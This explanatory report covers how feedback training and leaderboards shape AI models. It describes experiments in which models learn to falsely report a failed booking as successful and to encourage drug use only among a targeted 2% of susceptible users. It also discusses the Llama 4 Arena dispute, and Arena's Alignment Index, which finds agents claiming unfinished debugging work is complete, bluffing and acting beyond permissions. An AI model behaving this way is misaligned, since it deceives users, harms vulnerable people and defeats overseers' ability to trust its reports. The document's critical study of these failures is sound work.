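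In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them, even though it had already had safety training and had almost always behaved well at the start.

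The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and it gave harmful advice only to the 2%. The reward favors this behavior because a model that treats both groups alike gets poor ratings from one of them. The descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

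Such a model is hard to detect. It scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't include the cues that triggered its harmful behavior. Mixing in safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

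These experiments show how training on bad feedback can change a model, but not how often real people give such feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they used a small 2024 model that is very different from current ones. They also acknowledged that the setting in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice was unrealistic. Still, the result requires only a small susceptible minority and some way for the model to recognise them, which ChatGPT's memory feature could provide. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

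OpenAI later estimated that in a given sample of conversations 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, 0.07% would be 70 people. A model could treat them much worse without noticeably changing average satisfaction, and if they enjoyed it, the average would rise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Satisfaction data could not have revealed these cases, though the cases don't show that training on clicks caused the crises or that ChatGPT singled these people out.

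### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Many users found GPT-5 cold and demanded GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

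Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some people had spent months adjusting their prompts and routines to its behaviour. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote, comparing it to clever people with bad manners.

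The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how the most committed users felt but not how many users felt that way. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and how companies govern AI. So part of the anger was about OpenAI withdrawing a product that people had paid for, and withdrawing a less agreeable model might have provoked some of it too.

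It is also unclear what people missed. The protesters often said that the newer models lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim in a clinical comparison of GPT-4o and its successors and did not support it. The protesters may have been reacting to the newer models' readiness to disagree, or to a change in manner that felt like a loss of empathy. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

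OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described another user revolt, partly over the current model's colder personality. The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because it appears to count free users, who could not select GPT-4o, and because most people never change a default. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of daily users is hundreds of thousands of people.

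The protest shows that a sizeable group wanted a warm and agreeable model strongly enough to campaign for it, though most users moved on or never noticed. It also influenced later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people choose a friendlier tone or adjust the warmth. That may be a reasonable compromise, since a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. If ChatGPT's users resemble Cheng and colleagues' participants, who rewarded agreement but not warmth, a warmth setting will satisfy some of the people who miss GPT-4o, but not those who miss having it agree with them.

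### Whether longer-term measures fix the problem

Developers can respond to these problems by measuring satisfaction over a longer period. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". *Position* (2026) similarly argues that ratings from a single session train models to avoid discomfort in the moment, even when some discomfort would be better for the user. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

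The best evidence in favour comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a shop assistant that knows the features of three products and a customer who doesn't. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. Training the assistant on ratings given straight after the chat raised satisfaction but pushed the customers' average score below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

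The researchers then had the simulated customers give their ratings after learning how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction and the customers' scores now rose together, and the assistant said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The method also worked for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study, real participants got better results from the assistant trained this way and were more satisfied with it. The training used simulated customers and small models. Each product either met a requirement or did not, so outcomes were much easier to judge than usual.

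Finding out whether the television had 8K resolution helped these customers. A later rating is useful only if the person has learned something in between, and many long-term measures that developers already collect don't require that. The most common is whether users come back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to the version of GPT-4o that was later withdrawn. A developer that had looked only at daily returns instead of thumbs ratings would have launched the same update.

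Han and colleagues also found in Meta's data that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The team took this as a sign that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction, but it could equally mean that people who enjoy a cheerful chatbot both give more hearts and come back more.

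For some people, heavy use is a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, they went on more than 50% longer. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so neither finding shows that long conversations cause harm, but developers can't treat long conversations as proof of benefit.

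At work, whether people keep using a tool may be a poor measure of their satisfaction with it. Many people keep using software they dislike because their employer has paid for it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimated how positive or negative software developers sounded in their prompts and checked whether they were still using the tool weeks later. The correlation was 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

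OpenAI says returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people abandon tools that never help them. But a company earns money from returning users whether or not it has helped them. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer under that pressure has little reason to look for faults in a measure that is going up.

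A more careful approach is to track several behaviours at once. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts a range of user behaviours over different periods and lets the developer reward some and penalise others. With Meta's hearts, this could have exposed the problem with "bye" earlier, if hearts went up while people left sooner. It would do less to catch a wrong answer that people enjoy, act on and come back for.

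To catch that, someone has to find out what happened to the tenant. A developer could write to a random sample of users from both halves of an A/B test a month later and ask whether the advice had worked. About 1,600 replies from each half would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though the people who reply may not be typical. The survey would work well for advice about boilers, televisions and tenancy law. It would be much less reliable for advice about a quarrel between two sisters, because if the chatbot convinced one sister that she was right, she will probably still think so a month later, and the developer won't have asked the other sister.

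## How developers tuned models for the leaderboard: Llama 4 and the 2025 dispute

Training a model on thumbs-up clicks makes it better at earning them. A developer can similarly tune for Arena's voters by entering many versions of a model in battles and keeping the one voters like most. Meta appears to have done this with Llama 4. In April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for a version of the model that the public could not download. At the end of that month, thirteen researchers, most of them at the AI developer Cohere, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that Arena's rules let a few large companies routinely select models this way.

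### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open model, which anyone could download and run. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version Meta released was different. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that testers soon noticed the Maverick available elsewhere performed differently from the one on Arena, even when they used the standing instructions Meta recommended.

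Arena then tested the downloadable version, which Meta had advertised with another model's score, and it came 32nd. It ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. The rank makes the model look somewhat worse than it was, because many models in that part of the table have nearly the same score. The released version was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines many standard tests into one index, places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at launch.

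The experimental version wrote long, carefully structured answers. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, and a journalist who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong. This is one journalist's impression and includes no count, but it fits the later finding that correcting for tone and emoji lowered the model's score.

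Spider, the code name of a variant that Meta tested before the launch, illustrates the style. When the Cohere group asked Meta's variants who they were, most said something like "Llama, trained by Meta." Spider began one reply with "Very direct and refreshing!", went on for several paragraphs and ended by inviting another question. It also gave different explanations of the name LLaMA in two replies, so at least one must be wrong. The researchers did not establish whether spider was the version that Meta later advertised.

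### What Meta and Arena said

Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. His denial may well be true, but it does not address whether Meta tuned a model to the tastes of Arena's voters. Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak, and developers can do this kind of tuning without seeing any.

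Arena put most of the blame on Meta. In the statement Willison reproduced, it said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also promised to update its rules. But it had published the customised model's score, under a name that included "Experimental", before the released version had a score.

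Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left to found his own company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The quoted remarks don't name Arena, but they describe what happened there.

Voters apparently kept liking the experimental version of Maverick for as long as Arena showed it to them, and its popularity was not a statistical accident. When LMArena later released its ranking code, it included an example ranking in which this version scored 1,067 ± 8 on a scale centred near 1,000, 11 points below ChatGPT-4o and 6 above Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same table includes a DeepSeek model from the end of May 2025, so the votes extend at least that far past the launch.

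### Counting the private variants

In late 2024, the Cohere group noticed that Arena was showing its open model Aya Expanse less often than the big companies' models. It asked Arena why, and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing several private variants at once. The researchers disclose this history and Cohere's own place on the leaderboard. Both give them a motive to criticize Arena, but most of their evidence comes from counts that anyone watching the site could have made.

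"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had published most of this data and had privately shared 43,729 battles involving Cohere's models. The paper also used 14,300 entries from old versions of the leaderboard. None of this data showed the private variants, because Arena removes them before publishing.

To find these, the researchers wrote a program that visited Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. It asked both models "Who are you?", then asked a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations where a model names itself, so the visits should not have affected the ranking.

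In 5,864 battles, the program found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller search of Arena's ranking for image understanding found 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. The program found none from universities, though there were 14 variants it could not identify.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of Arena's own test systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. The attribution of seven of Meta's 27 variants, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, rests on 18 answers in total. The researchers also write in places that Meta tested all 27 in a single month, but in their own records, two appear in February and most of the others in March. These corrections are small, and Arena's point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute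 the count of 27.

Arena denied that the policy was secret or favoured anyone. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted them that April, a year before the paper. However, the passage he quoted says only that developers can test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but a small developer could easily not have realised that it was allowed to enter twenty versions and publish one.

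Arena also replied that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they make more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Google and Meta. The policy also gives an advantage to developers that can train many variants, because a university that can afford to train only one finished model has no other versions to choose from.

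The researchers suspected that the practice began before the three months their data covered. On 14 November 2024, a new Gemini model took first place. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took it back the next day. Training a model takes longer than a day, so Google must have had the second one nearly ready. This shows that Google had several good versions, but not how many it had tested on Arena.

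### How much luck is worth

Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of one model. They all have the same true score, but each measured score contains some random error, so one copy will come out on top by luck. If the developer publishes only that copy's score, the expected gain is

$$\text{gain}=s\,e_N$$

Here *s* is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score. The number *e*<sub>N</sub> is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27. An Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points once a model has around 4,800 votes, which gives these gains:

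| Identical copies tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

Going from one copy to ten gains 8 points, and going from ten to 27 gains only 2 more. The combined 10 points still matter at the top of the leaderboard, where the first two models are often less than 10 points apart.

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated the benefit of private testing at about 100 points. The later version gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one line still has the old figure. LMArena objected that the simulation behind these numbers did not use LMArena's votes or rules. LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

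The two sides are much closer than these figures suggest, because they were measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are for identical copies, while the 50 points are for variants that differ in how much voters like them. For identical copies, the formula above gives 14 points, and an appendix to the later version of the paper gives 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates when there are few variants.

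Cohere also tried the tactic on the real leaderboard by submitting the same small model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, each about 20 points, overlap, so there was no evidence of a difference. Two identical copies with margins that wide will typically end up about 12 points apart, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the complaint was that a developer could publish the higher score and discard the lower one, which is possible even when the margins overlap.

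If Arena keeps collecting votes on the published copy, that copy's score will drift back towards its true value, because the new votes don't repeat the chance errors in the earlier ones. Arena stressed this in its reply, and it also follows from the researchers' formula. The advantage from luck lasts only for the first weeks after a launch, but that is when developers advertise the score and journalists report it.

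### How much selection is worth

Real variants are not identical. Towards the end of development, a company usually has several candidates that it trained slightly differently, and voters may prefer some of them. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. The best of *N* variants will then score above the average variant by

$$e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

A share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²) of the winner's lead over the average variant is real, and the rest is luck. The paper uses 20 points as an example of how much variants might differ. With *τ* at 20, *s* at 5 and 27 variants, the winner leads the average by about 41 points. Of these, 39 come from choosing a variant that voters really like more, and the other 2 come from luck and will disappear with new votes.

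Nobody outside the companies knows the right value of *τ*. Cohere provided one data point by entering two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in its internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Their margins of error overlap slightly, but a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time if voters liked both versions equally. Voters therefore probably preferred one version, but a single pair can't show how much variants differ in general.

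Arena does not consider this kind of gain a problem, and argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a fair point if voters prefer a variant because it is better. A developer with 27 candidates has to choose one, and asking thousands of people is more sensible than asking the staff. Buyers also get the chosen model rather than the average candidate, so the higher score describes what they are buying.

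But variants also differ in ways that win votes without making the model more useful. If half the variance in true scores comes from qualities that would help users anywhere, and half from manner, such as spider's enthusiasm, then choosing the best of 27 variants gains about 19 points from each. Arena can't separate the two gains, however many votes it collects. A developer that tests only one variant gets neither gain, so its model may rank below one that is no more useful.

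The experimental Maverick seems to have been an extreme case, because Meta customised it for conversation. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argued that allowing developers to choose among dozens of variants "very actively" encourages them to game the system. Arena had first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which stops anyone from simply reporting their highest result. Willison pointed out that this misses the objection, because the company can see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

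### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Private variants also give developers data. A developer that hosts its own model, as the large companies do, receives every prompt from that model's battles. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for up to 20% of the data involving its models. Running more variants puts a developer in more battles, so it collects more prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

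The researchers used the number of battles each company's models had appeared in to estimate its share of the data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. But the lower figure counts only models under fully open licences, which excludes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Adding the paper's two open categories gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

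Sampling rates also varied. On its busiest day in the researchers' data, one Google model appeared in 52 of 152 battles, or 34%, and an OpenAI model reached the same share. The highest daily share was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and about 3% for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Each figure is rough because it comes from a single day with 100 to 200 observed battles. A company with 25 models on the site also has many more chances of an unusually busy day than a company with three.

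Even so, the gap is far too wide to be chance, and LMArena did not deny it. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. The researchers complained that this contradicted Arena's stated policy, but their appendix describes the policy as giving extra weight to new models and those in the top ten. This weakens their claim that Arena broke its promise, though their complaint about unequal exposure still stands. Arena's weighting keeps extra exposure from raising a model's score directly, but the developer still gets more prompts.

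### Training on Arena's prompts

Arena prompts are valuable partly because some of them recur. Of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-copies. A developer that trains on one month's prompts has therefore seen some of the next month's. The prompts also cover some topics more than others. In one public set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

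To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained a small Cohere model in three ways, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. They then tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from those its users had submitted. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

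| Training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that training on Arena data makes a model better at Arena and little else. They called their estimate of the gain conservative, because they didn't tune the training and large companies may have five to ten times as much data.

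LMArena replied that the result is not evidence of how real people would vote, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. This is too dismissive, since Arena's team built ArenaHard to predict its rankings and the two agree closely across models. But that agreement comes from models that had not been specially trained as in this experiment. Such training can improve a model's ArenaHard score more than its Arena ranking, which is what the researchers were warning about. The reported 112% gain is an increase in win rate on ArenaHard alone, and is no reason to expect a similar gain on the leaderboard.

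MMLU is also a poor choice for showing that the gains are narrow. It tests factual knowledge, which a short round of training on conversations rarely changes much, even if it makes the model more helpful. The Arena data may have taught this model to answer open questions well. Difficult chat prompts from another source would have been a better comparison. If the model had improved on those too, that would suggest the Arena data is good training material, and if it hadn't, the case for overfitting would be much stronger. The experiment does show that access to the data greatly improves performance on questions like Arena's, which is enough to make unequal access matter.

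It doesn't show that any company trained on the data in this way, though the researchers thought it likely, given the value of a high rank. A company could also benefit without training on any of the prompts, for example by looking at what Arena's users ask about and adjusting its own training material to match.

### Models that stopped appearing

Arena also retires models. Its public code listed 47 as retired in spring 2025, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 were hardly appearing, averaging ten battles or fewer over seven weeks. They called all 205 "silently deprecated", although their own percentages by licence type imply that the total includes models Arena had officially retired. That would leave about 170 that disappeared without notice.

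About 88% of open models had been removed, compared with 80% of closed ones. That difference is smaller than the rest of the complaint might suggest, and some removals are unavoidable because companies shut down old models. The stronger objection is that developers could not tell which of their models Arena was still testing.

Removing a model can also distort the scores of those that remain, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retires a model that is good at Russian before those prompts arrive, its record will consist mostly of battles in English. Those battles will still raise the scores of the models that won them, although the same models might have lost to it on the later Russian prompts.

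The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. One model lost 90% of its early battles against a particular rival but would have won 80% of the later ones. Retiring the first model halfway through changed the positions of all four. Real models' results rarely reverse so completely, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

### What changed in the rules

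The researchers made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them in full:

| Recommendation of April 2025 | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at the same rate | No such rule |
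| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually appear at equal rates, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list since June 2025 |

Arena also made its own change to how it labels scores. In its reply to the paper, it proposed marking a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it introduced in September 2025 is broader but vaguer. It marks the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes have come in, regardless of the number of variants. This deals well with luck, provided that readers notice the label, but it doesn't address selection, because new votes don't remove its effect.

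The rules that respond most directly to Llama 4 cover models listed on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. By April 2026, the developer of such a model had to confirm in writing that the listed model was identical to the release version, and had to release it within two weeks. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept second place with a version it never released. The April 2026 rules still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, so a company could influence a model's manner on Arena without changing the model. The current version of the rules no longer mentions this option.

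Arena has become less open about its voting data. LMArena's 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that, from July, Arena would share all the votes behind the public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it. By April 2026, the rules promised only "a fraction of the data", perhaps to make manipulation harder or to protect what Arena sells to developers.

Private testing continues, and Arena's rules allow unreleased models to appear in up to 80% of battles. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, which is investor research, reports more than 300 pre-release tests so far, and some of the companies running them also pay Arena for evaluations. Singh, Nan and colleagues have not dropped their objections, and presented the same main findings at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025.

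In 2025, Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and their scores, which would be simpler than a ban. Readers could then tell whether a company had one popular version among 27 or a whole family of models that voters liked. Arena has these figures for every variant that collects enough votes, but still shares them only with the developer.

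## Scoring what agents did instead of which answer users liked

A chat voter judges an answer mainly by reading it. An agent, a model that carries out longer tasks with tools, also leaves a record of the files it changed, the commands it ran and the errors it encountered. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that uses these records as well as users' reactions. In October Arena added an index of how often agents mislead their users or exceed their instructions. A convincing answer doesn't change the record, so these rankings could reveal failures that voters miss. However, most of the main agent score still depends on users' approval.

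### One agent, chosen at random

In Arena's Agent Mode, users work with a single agent in each session instead of comparing two. Arena picks the model at random and doesn't reveal which one it is, even after the user gives feedback. In one week, Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks, about a quarter of which involved writing or debugging code. The average session included 16.5 tool calls. In 59% of cases, users began by handing over a whole job or letting the agent work by itself, which is much closer to how businesses use agents than a short chat is.

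Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, as in an A/B test. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest problems might pick the most expensive ones and make those models' success rates look worse than they should.

Arena calls its method causal tracing. For each measure, it takes the average outcome in one model's sessions and subtracts the average across all models:

$$\hat\tau_m=\frac{\sum_{i:\,M_i=m}w_iY_i}{\sum_{i:\,M_i=m}w_i}-\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

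Here *M*<sub>i</sub> is the model in session *i*, and *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the outcome, for instance 1 if the user confirmed the task was done and 0 if not. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the model's chance of being picked if all models were equally likely, divided by its actual chance.

Suppose Arena gives model A 80% of sessions and model B 20%, and users confirm success in 70% of A's sessions and 50% of B's. The plain average over all sessions is 66%, which would put A 4 points above average and B 16 below. Weighting each of B's sessions four times as heavily as each of A's brings the average to 60%, so A scores +10 and B −10.

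Arena also gives recent sessions more weight and averages a model's effects on all the measures into one score. At launch, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on its "High" setting led with +10.7%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. The average combines unlike things, such as users' approval and the number of attempts it takes to fix a failed command, so GPT 5.5's score doesn't mean that it completed 10.7% more tasks. The scores are also relative, so when a strong new model joins, the other models' scores fall slightly.

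Arena may switch the user to a different model if a response looks likely to fail and break the session, according to its guide to Agent Mode, Arena (2026). This could weaken the randomisation. Arena doesn't explain in the guide which model's score such a session counts towards. If it counts towards the replacement's score, or Arena leaves it out, the original model's score won't fully reflect its failures.

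### Mistakes that used to earn points

A fair comparison must also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Arena's original steerability measure left these out because it covered only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 40 of 100 tasks and fixes 36, while model B makes mistakes in five and fixes three. A would score 90% and B 60%, although A leaves four mistakes unfixed and B only two. On 30 September, Arena extended the measure to every reply it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time.

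The measure of failed commands had the same flaw. Agents run many of their commands in bash, a program that carries out typed instructions, and Arena counted how many attempts a model needed to get a working command after an error. A model that never made an error got no credit. Any later command that worked counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the one that failed. Since 12 October Arena has measured failures per command instead. This is better, but a model could still lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands that are almost certain to work.

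Users' clicks have a similar gap that is harder to close. Arena judges whether a task succeeded by the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button. If users who give up on a poor model tend to close the page instead of clicking "disapprove", its success rate will look better than it is.

### How much of the score is still approval

Arena describes its agent ranking as going "far beyond human preference". That was more accurate in June than after the revision of 18 November. The original ranking averaged five measures, and the current one gives equal weight to four:

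| Measure at launch | Measure since the revision | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Task completion | Users' clicks on approve or disapprove |
| Praise versus complaint | Unchanged | What users write to the agent |
| Steerability | Now covers every reply that Arena can judge | Whether users accept, correct or reject the work |
| Bash recovery | Bash reliability | Errors from the computer |
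| Tool hallucination | No longer in the score | Calls to tools that do not exist |

The share of the score that comes from the computer instead of the user has therefore fallen from two fifths to one quarter. Arena's old rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failed command, so an AI judge now classifies each command by its purpose and by whether the agent caused the error. This is probably more accurate, but that quarter of the score now depends partly on another model's classifications instead of a mechanical count.

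Approval of an agent's work is still often better evidence than a vote on a chat answer. Someone who asked for a website can open it and see whether the buttons work before clicking "approve". But someone who asked for a market analysis may not notice that the agent made up a figure. Approval is only as reliable as the user's ability to check the result, and users often delegate the work they would find hardest to check.

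The average can also hide where a lead comes from. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) applies the four measures to coding sessions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it on 22 November with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. On task completion, it came second with 1,338 points, eight behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs about a quarter as much per task. If the index is a simple average on the same scale, Fable 5.2 must average about 1,537 on the other three measures. Its overall lead would then come from praise, corrections and command errors, not from users confirming more often that the job was done.

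### When the user's correction is wrong

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to work out the sales tax in a spreadsheet. The agent correctly treats the prices as including tax. The owner, who has forgotten how the spreadsheet works, says the prices exclude tax. If the agent changes the calculation and the owner is satisfied, Arena counts the reply as a success. If the agent instead explains why the first version was right, Arena counts the reply as a failure unless the owner is persuaded.

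So the measure rewards giving in to a mistaken user, except when the agent can change the user's mind. The September revision probably reduced this reward in one way, by making corrections only part of the measure. But it also gives repeated corrections more weight than ones the agent resolves immediately, and an agent that keeps disagreeing will often get the same correction twice.

Agents already give in nearly every time a user corrects them. Arena found that the agents sounded assertive or firm in 26% of these cases but declined to make the change in only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4%. Most of this compliance may be reasonable. A user who wants a blue button instead of a green one can't be mistaken about it, and an agent that has misread a file should fix the error.

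It becomes a problem if users are often wrong about facts. If 10% of their corrections were wrong, agents would give in to at least 73% of the wrong ones, even if they never refused a correct one. Nobody has published the real share of corrections that are wrong. The models all refuse so rarely that refusals probably have little effect on their current ranking, but a developer that trained its agent to push back more would risk a lower score.

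Training an agent on this measure could have the same effect as training a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks. The measure would be better if someone checked a sample of corrections against the files and counted an agent's refusal as a success when the user was wrong.

### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, looks for misbehaviour whether or not the user noticed it. In AI research, alignment means roughly how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions, according to Arena (2026), and counts three failures:

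| Failure | Arena's definition | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Acting beyond the user's request or permissions | Deleting files without permission |
| False attribution | Attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts | Writing that the user approved a change they never saw |
| Deceptive completion | Claiming that a task is complete when it is not | Reporting checks that the agent never ran |

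Arena looks for these failures with written rubrics, an AI judge and human review. An AI judge can do this better than it can rate two essays, because it can often check an agent's claim against what the agent did. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, the judge can look for the command that ran them. Arena's fact-checking of chat answers misses such claims.

Arena found deceptive completion in about 10% of sessions overall and 48% of debugging sessions. A debugging session usually ends with the agent claiming that the bug is gone, which gives it an obvious opportunity to overstate what it did. Users who believe the claim have good reason to click "approve", so the same session can count as a success in the main agent ranking and as a failure in the Alignment Index.

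Arena had already seen signs of this in June, when it looked at requests with several parts. Agents covered every part in 58% of cases and left one incomplete in 34%. In the other 8% they silently dropped a part. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent could have told the user about unfinished work but presented the result as complete.

If the sessions divide evenly, each model has about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in a tenth of them, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the index can separate models that differ by two or three points on deceptive completion. Rare failures are much harder to measure. A model that did something disastrous in none of its 3,300 sessions could still do it about once in every 1,100, or about 900 times in a million tasks.

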